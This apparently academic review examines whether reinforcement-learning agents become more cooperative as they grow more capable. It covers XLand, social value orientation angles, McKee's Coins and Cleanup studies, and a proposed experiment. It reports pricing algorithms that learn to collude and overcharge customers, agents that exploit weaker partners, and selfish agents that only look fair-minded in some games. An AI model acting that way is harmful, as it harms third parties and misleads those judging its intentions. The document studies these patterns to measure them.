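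Leibo and colleagues' results have weaknesses too. They compared only two network sizes, and a larger network is not always more capable. Willi (2026) notes in *Intelligent Interaction at Scale*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, that adding parameters to an agent trained by deep reinforcement learning often leaves its performance unchanged or makes it worse. The two measures of social behaviour are also rough. Firing the beam counts as aggression even if the shot misses, and a wolf that happens to be near the prey counts as cooperating. Larger networks might just be better at chasing, so that both wolves tend to arrive at about the same time. Still, the two games show that if cooperation increases with capability in one game, that is no reason to expect the same in another.

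### Stronger learners in repeated games

Agents that meet the same partner repeatedly have another reason to cooperate, because the partner can answer defection with defection. Capable agents might be expected to notice this, but the results depend a good deal on how the agents learn. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes two reinforcement learners in the prisoner's dilemma that reach high cooperation, low cooperation or complete defection, depending on how fast they learn and how much weight they give to later reward.

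Experiments by Weis and colleagues are the most recent evidence that the ability to adapt to a co-player during a match can lead to cooperation. Pairs of agents that had learned to do this came to cooperate, and pairs that had no need to learn it did not. The researchers repeated the comparison in 10 training runs with different random starting points, so it is stronger evidence than the history of a single XLand agent. They suggest that large language models, which already adapt to the text they are given and are trained on very varied data, could come to cooperate in the same way.

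But when only one of two players had learned to exploit the other's ability to adapt, that player took the larger share. Mutual cooperation emerged only when two such players trained against each other. As in XLand, evenly matched players cooperated, and a player with an advantage exploited it. The study varied one specific ability in one game, so it can't show whether generally more capable agents cooperate more.

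Economists have asked a similar question about programs that set prices. Two rival sellers both earn more, at their customers' expense, if both keep their prices high. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of this research, describes an experiment that compared a simple learning program with a stronger one based on a deep Q-network. The stronger learners started colluding sooner than the simple ones but ended with lower average profits. When a stronger learner met a simple one, it exploited the simple learner instead of colluding. A later revision of *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports Frick's 2026 finding that a more modern learning method reaches prices above the competitive level much sooner than the simple one.

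These findings fit the idea that stronger learners find cooperation faster, but economists disagree about the cause. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites Abada and Lambin, who attribute the apparent collusion of simple learners to imperfect exploration, not sophistication. On their account, the programs keep prices high because they haven't tried the alternatives thoroughly enough, so programs that explored better might collude less. The pricing studies also show that cooperation between capable agents can harm everyone else. When an agent colludes with its rival to overcharge customers, its interest in profit leads it both to cooperate with the rival and to harm the customers.

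### Cooperative capabilities and cooperative dispositions

Work on cooperative AI, a field that Allan Dafoe and colleagues helped define in 2020, commonly distinguishes cooperative capabilities from cooperative dispositions. A cooperative capability is a skill that makes working together possible, such as understanding what a partner wants, communicating with it or making promises it can rely on. A cooperative disposition is a readiness to use such skills for joint benefit, even when the agent could gain more by not doing so.

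An agent can have the skills needed for cooperation without being ready to cooperate. In XLand's version of rock-paper-scissors, the later agent noticed which sphere its co-player was holding, as a good partner would need to, but used this to steal the sphere. Willi makes the same point about opponent shaping, a family of methods in which an agent considers how its actions will affect what its co-players learn. Such an agent can steer others towards outcomes that benefit everyone or only itself.

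The readiness without the skills is harder to see, because it looks like indifference, so a rise in observed cooperation can come from skill alone. Suppose that an agent is willing to cooperate in a share d of its matches, and that each player manages to do its part with probability c. Cooperation succeeds only if the agent is willing and both players do their part:

observed cooperation = d × c(agent) × c(partner)

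If d stays at 0.8 throughout and c is 0.5 for both players, they cooperate in 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of matches. If training raises c to 0.9 for both, the figure rises to about 65%. If the improved agent then plays with a beginner whose c is 0.1, it falls to about 7%. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce both of the reported trends in Chicken without any change in disposition. Stooke and colleagues offer the same kind of explanation.

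XLand's probe games therefore measured how often agents cooperated, and the rise most likely came from greater cooperative capability. The games did not measure cooperative disposition, because they never offered the agent a clear choice between a larger reward for itself and a better result for both. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, saying that their simple agents have no internal variable that directly corresponds to social value orientation, a personality trait psychologists use to describe how much someone cares about others' results. A change in that trait therefore cannot explain why wolves with a larger network hunted together more often.

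A defender of the growth view could reply that this standard is too high. Many people cooperate only with those who cooperate in return, and we still say that they have a cooperative disposition. Perhaps capable agents acquire this conditional kind, and the XLand agent dominated weak partners only because they failed to do their share. But a beginner who can't find the pyramid hasn't refused to cooperate, so an agent that responded to ill will and made allowance for incompetence would have no reason to treat it as a rival. However, even if the XLand agent did respond to ill will, it might not be able to tell an unwilling partner from an incompetent one, because it never sees its co-player's goal.

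## Which observations would tell the three views apart

All three views can explain most of what Stooke and colleagues observed, partly because their experiments never clearly tested the XLand agent in games where treating another player well would reduce its own reward. To tell the views apart, researchers need a measure of how much an agent cares about a co-player's reward, and games in which different amounts of caring lead to different choices.

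### Concern for others as an angle

Psychologists express a person's social value orientation as the weight they give to others' rewards relative to their own. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) traces the idea to Messick and McClintock in 1968 and its geometric form to Griesinger and Livingston in 1973. In that form the weight is an angle θ, and a player maximises

U = cos(θ) × (own reward) + sin(θ) × (other's reward)

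A selfish player has an angle of 0°, which gives its own reward a weight of cos(0°) = 1 and the other player's reward a weight of sin(0°) = 0. At 45° a player counts both rewards equally, and at 90° it cares only about the other player's reward. Negative angles represent spite. At −45°, for example, a player tries to maximise its lead over the other.

Psychologists estimate a person's angle by offering choices between ways of dividing points. One widely used test, published by Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf in 2011, has six items. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reproduces several of them, because in its experiments a language model receives a person's answers and predicts their choices in another game. The options in the first item run from 100 points for oneself and 50 for the other to 50 for oneself and 100 for the other. People below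 45° should take the first option and people above 45° the last. In the next item, the options run from 85 and 15 to 100 and 50. Selfish and kind people both take 100 and 50, since only someone below about −23° would give up 15 points to make the other lose 35. This item can therefore detect strong spite but can't tell selfishness from kindness.

### Why pure cooperation and pure competition reveal so little

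Many of XLand's games have the same weakness as that second item. Suppose that two players always receive the same reward r, as when both want the pyramid near the sphere. Then

U = (cos θ + sin θ) × r

The bracket is positive for every angle between −45° and 135°, so all players in this range want r to be as large as possible. A selfish player, a very kind one and a mildly spiteful one will therefore all carry the pyramid to the sphere.

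Now suppose that exactly one player scores at each timestep, as in hide and seek. The other's reward is then 1 − r, and

U = sin θ + (cos θ − sin θ) × r

The first term is constant. The bracket is positive for every angle between −135° and 45°, so every player in this range tries to be the one who scores.

The two ranges overlap between −45° and 45°. Agents at −30°, 0° and 30° would all help in the first game and compete in the second, so an agent that switches from helping to competing could have any of these angles. The switch does rule out angles outside this overlap, because a hider above 45° would let the seeker see it, and an agent below −45° would keep the pyramid away from the sphere even though it would lose its own reward.

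Some fully competitive XLand games could in principle reveal a little more, because the competitiveness formula leaves out states in which nobody scores. In King of the Hill, neither player scores while both stand on the summit. If a co-player is already there and the agent can't push it off, the agent can't score, but it can stop the co-player from scoring by climbing up. A kind agent would stay below, while a spiteful one would climb. But a selfish agent would probably climb too, in the hope of winning the summit.

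### Putting a price on kindness

Suppose that an agent can either earn 10 and leave the other player with 0, or earn 8 and leave the other with 8. It prefers the second option if

8 cos θ + 8 sin θ > 10 cos θ

This simplifies to tan θ > 2/8, so the agent's choice changes at about 14°. More generally, an agent with an angle between −90° and 90° will give up c of its own reward to give the other player b if tan θ > c/b. Researchers can narrow down the agent's angle by varying c.

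| First option (own reward, other's reward) | Second option | Agents that prefer the second option |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 10, 8 | Above 0° |
| 10, 0 | 9, 8 | Above 7° |
| 10, 0 | 8, 8 | Above 14° |
| 10, 0 | 6, 8 | Above 27° |
| 10, 0 | 2, 8 | Above 45° |
| 10, 8 | 9, 0 | Below −7° |

An agent that gives up 2 points but refuses to give up 4 has an angle between 14° and 27°. The last row tests for spite, since the agent must give up 1 point to take 8 from the other player. XLand's conflict-avoidance game resembles the first row at best, because the agent gave up nothing by choosing the peaceful option.

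Paying 2 to give someone 8 is fairly modest generosity. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) lists the usual categories: individualistic between about −12° and 22°, prosocial up to 57° and altruistic above that. A person at 18° would pay the 2, leaving both people with 8, and still count as individualistic.

XLand could offer such a choice if researchers moved the free sphere further away. Suppose the agent can start scoring after 100 timesteps by taking the contested sphere, which leaves the other player with nothing. If it fetches the free one, both players start scoring after 260. The agent would then score for 800 or 640 of the 900 timesteps, the same ratio as 10 to 8. But XLand's training discounted later reward by 1% per timestep, which makes the early start worth about five times as much as the late one. The agent would therefore switch to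 the free sphere at 76° instead of 14°, and even an agent that counted both players' rewards equally would take the contested sphere. Researchers have to use the agent's own discount to calculate how much reward it gives up by fetching the free sphere, or they will mistake impatience for selfishness.

### Training agents to have a chosen angle

Researchers can also set an agent's concern for others by including the other players' rewards in its training reward. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, did this in two five-player games in which agents earn points by picking apples. In HarvestPatch, a patch never grows back once someone picks its last apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if players leave the orchard from time to time to clean a river.

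For each game, the researchers trained 12 populations of 30 agents in which every agent had the same angle, and 80 populations with a mixture of angles. The table gives the average total reward and a measure of equality, from 0 when one agent gets everything to 1 when all get the same.

| Angles in the population | HarvestPatch: total | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
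|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations with high angles did much better overall, but when all agents were at 90°, most of them worked for the group while a few collected the apples. The researchers also examined one successful mixed population in each game, and found that agents with higher angles more often spared the last apples in HarvestPatch and cleaned more of the river in Cleanup.

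The angle clearly affected how the agents treated each other, but the researchers didn't test the agents alone, so it is unclear how much skill and concern varied separately. An agent that gains nothing from cleaning the river has little reason to learn how, so the selfish agents may have lacked the skill as well as the motive.

The reward in this study also measured something slightly different from concern:

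U = own reward − w × | θ − actual angle |

Here w is a fixed weight, and the actual angle describes how the players' rewards were divided. The agent is penalized when this division differs from its target. If a 45° agent gets 2 points while the others average 4, it can reduce the penalty by making the others lose 2 points each, which an agent that cared about their rewards would not want.

### Warmth and competence

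McKee's later study with Bai and Fiske, *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2022), switched to the cosine and sine formula and varied skill separately from concern. It used a game called Coins, in which two players collect coins of two colours, with one colour assigned to each player. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If the agent leaves such a coin and its co-player picks it up, the agent gets 0 and the co-player gets 1. Compared with taking the coin, leaving it therefore gives the agent 1 point less and the co-player 3 points more, so leaving it becomes the better choice above about 18°.

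The researchers trained agents at 0° and 45°, on either side of this point. They also made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its actions with random ones. In three experiments, 501 people played with the agents and rated them on five-point scales. The average ratings in the first experiment were:

| Agents compared | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 2.52 | 2.10 |
| 0° | 0.75 | 2.42 |
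| Steady | 1.55 | 2.53 |
| Clumsy | 1.73 | 2.00 |

The angle mainly affected how warm an agent seemed, and clumsiness mainly affected how competent it seemed, but people also judged the 45° agents to be less competent than the selfish ones. The 45° agents did learn more slowly and collect fewer coins, partly because a considerate player in Coins leaves some coins uncollected. Clumsiness also made the 45° agents take more of the other player's coins. Someone who only counted coins could therefore underestimate how skilled a considerate agent is, as well as how much a clumsy agent cares about the other player.

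People preferred the agents that seemed warmer, but in the first two experiments, the more competent an agent seemed, the less they liked it as a partner. They even preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the steady selfish one. This makes sense if skill makes a selfish player better at taking other people's coins.

McKee and colleagues added the clumsiness after training, so the ratings don't show how an agent's treatment of others changes as it learns. Their training curves are more useful for that. The 45° agents, which had a fixed concern for the other player, learned to leave that player's coins alone, and the players' combined score rose. The 0° agents, which had no such concern, quickly got better at collecting coins but never learned to leave the other player's, and their combined score stayed around zero. Greater skill did not make these agents cooperate, which counts against a strong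 version of the growth view. However, this is only one game, and the curves appear to come from a single training run for each angle.

### More games, and agents that only look considerate

In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained agents with social value orientation angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° on versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt, with three training runs for each game. Agents with higher angles made more cooperative choices.

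In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim 0. Under the rule for costs and benefits, an agent should switch from defecting to cooperating once its angle passes 14° if its partner defects, or 34° if its partner cooperates. Two of the agents' angles are below both thresholds and two are above both. As the rule predicts, the agents learned either to cooperate or to defect, whatever their partner did.

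In the stag hunt, an agent that cares about its partner is more willing to take risks. Two players who hunt the stag together get 4 each, a player who hunts it alone gets 0, and the safe option always pays 2. A selfish agent should hunt the stag only if its partner does so at least half the time. For a 60° agent, about 18% is enough, because it also counts what its partner would lose by hunting alone.

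The researchers then trained purely selfish agents to play against these partners. In the stag hunt, the selfish agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken it did the opposite, and in the prisoner's dilemma it always defected. An observer who saw only the stag hunt might have thought the agent was fair-minded. Of these three games, only the prisoner's dilemma gives an agent a lower reward for cooperating whatever its partner does, and there the agent's selfishness was obvious.

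More recent studies mostly use social value orientation to shape or predict behaviour, without examining how it relates to skill. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) reports that changing agents' social preferences consistently changed how they gathered resources in Harvest and Cleanup. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines the altruism weight with a preference for fairness, which a single angle can't represent. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, the researchers told each language-model player its angle in words, and those with the highest angle used noticeably fewer "dirty" cards. A stated angle resembles one of XLand's goal descriptions, so a defender of the single-disposition view could say these players were only following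 instructions.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, come closest to comparing cooperation with general success across many agents. They analysed entries from 23 teams in a contest based on Melting Pot, a collection of multi-player test games. Agents with greater prosocial abilities sometimes scored higher overall, but some low-scoring agents cooperated better than high-scoring ones. The top entries tended to do well where cooperation wasn't needed, and the winner used rules its designers had written for particular games. A high score in a cooperation contest is therefore poor evidence of cooperation. Tešić and colleagues inferred these abilities from scores, so their study measured how well agents could cooperate, not their willingness to give up reward to benefit another player.

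The choice of task can also hide a disposition completely. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) describes a way to estimate a player's angle from its movements during play, but the method can only give values from 0° to 90°. Players in the task gain nothing by reducing each other's reward, so spite never shows up.

### Inferring concern from behaviour

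A player's own tastes can also look like concern. If an agent leaves a coin, it may want the co-player to have it, or it may just dislike that colour. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied when an observer can tell such explanations apart. In their model, a player in a two-player game maximises

own reward + λ × (other's reward)

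This is the angle formula divided by cos θ, so λ equals tan θ. They prove that watching a player in one group generally isn't enough to determine that player's own rewards, even if the observer already knows λ. Watching every player in two sufficiently different groups is enough to determine their rewards, up to a constant that doesn't affect choices. Adding one agent can create enough different groups to do this.

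Villin and Dimitrakakis's result suggests testing an agent with several different co-players, but they assume that players know one another's rewards. The XLand agent never saw its co-player's goal, so it could have cared about the co-player without knowing how to help.

### An experiment that could decide

None of these studies varied both concern and the amount of training while also measuring skill separately. An experiment that did so could have the following parts:

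1. *Training.* Researchers train agents at −30°, 0°, 30° and 60° and save checkpoints along the way. Half the agents at each angle see their co-player's goal and half don't. With ten independent runs for each of the eight combinations, this makes 80 runs.
2. *Matched skill.* They compare checkpoints that do equally well on solitary tasks, since agents with different angles may learn at different speeds. Some of these tasks give the agent a goal that its co-player will have later. If the agent can achieve it alone, a later refusal to help is unlikely to be due to a lack of skill.
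3. *Fixed co-players.* Every checkpoint meets the same active co-players, some weak and some strong, so that a change in its behaviour can't come from a change in its partner.
4. *Costly choices.* The agent can pay different prices to help or harm a co-player in games it hasn't trained on. The choice comes near the end, when the co-player can no longer repay a favour or take revenge.
5. *Shared and opposed goals.* The same costly choice appears in games where the players otherwise want the same thing and in games where they want opposite things.
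6. *A change during play.* The agent and an active co-player begin with a shared goal, and halfway through, the researchers negate the agent's goal. They compare the agent with a copy whose memory they erase at that moment. A costly compromise remains available, because a purely opposed game can't separate angles between −45° and 45°.

The agent now has a former partner to remember, unlike in XLand's test with motionless co-players. If it keeps helping that partner longer than the copy without a memory does, some of its behaviour was directed at the partner and not only at the goal.

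The ten independent runs make it easier to rule out chance. If concern were equally likely to rise or fall during training, it would rise in every run one time in eight with three runs, and about one time in a thousand with ten.

The number of degrees at which an agent's choices flip provides a common measure for all the tests. The three views predict different results:

| Test | Capability and disposition are independent | The agent has one constant disposition | Cooperation grows with capability |
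|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained at 0°, as skill increases | No consistent trend | Stay near 0° | Pay higher prices to help, in most runs |
| Agents trained at other angles | Each angle is possible at each level of skill | Each agent keeps the angle it was trained to have | Skilled agents become kinder, and spiteful ones become rarer |
| Same costly choice with shared and opposed goals | Kinder when goals are shared, if a new goal brings a new disposition | No difference | Skilled agents are kinder in both |
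| Goals become opposed during play | The agent soon opposes its former partner | The same, with no favours left over | Skilled agents pay for a compromise more often |

The first two views agree on much of this because they are partly about different things. The independence view is about which combinations of skill and disposition training can produce, while the single-disposition view is about what stays constant in one agent, so both could be true. The third test separates them only if defenders of independence claim that a new goal gives the agent a new disposition. If the agent gives up just as much when goals are opposed as when they are shared, that claim is wrong, but training might still be able to produce skilled agents with any disposition.

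The agents trained at 0° are the most important test of the growth view, because nothing in their reward favours concern for others. If they succeed more often at joint tasks as they become more skilled but still never give up any of their own reward to help others, only their cooperative capability has grown. If they start giving up reward in most runs, they have also become more willing to cooperate. That willingness might be only a habit, formed because cooperation usually increased their own reward in training, but it would still be a social disposition.

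The agents trained at 30° would help interpret any failure to cooperate. If they give up reward to help when they can see the co-player's goal but not when it is hidden, they are concerned for the co-player but can't work out what it wants. The XLand agent's behaviour alone could not distinguish this from a lack of concern. An agent might also be generous in one game and spiteful in another, even when both require the same sacrifice. In that case no single angle would describe it, and the assumption in all three views that it has a stable social disposition would be wrong.

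Researchers could run a small version with little compute. The agents in Coins trained for 50 million steps each, so 80 such runs would take 4 billion steps, about 2% of what DeepMind reported for each agent in XLand's final generation. But agents that only collect coins can't become capable in the broad sense that the growth view is about. Testing that view properly would require a world with many kinds of tasks, and agents that keep improving at them long after learning to move around and pick things up.
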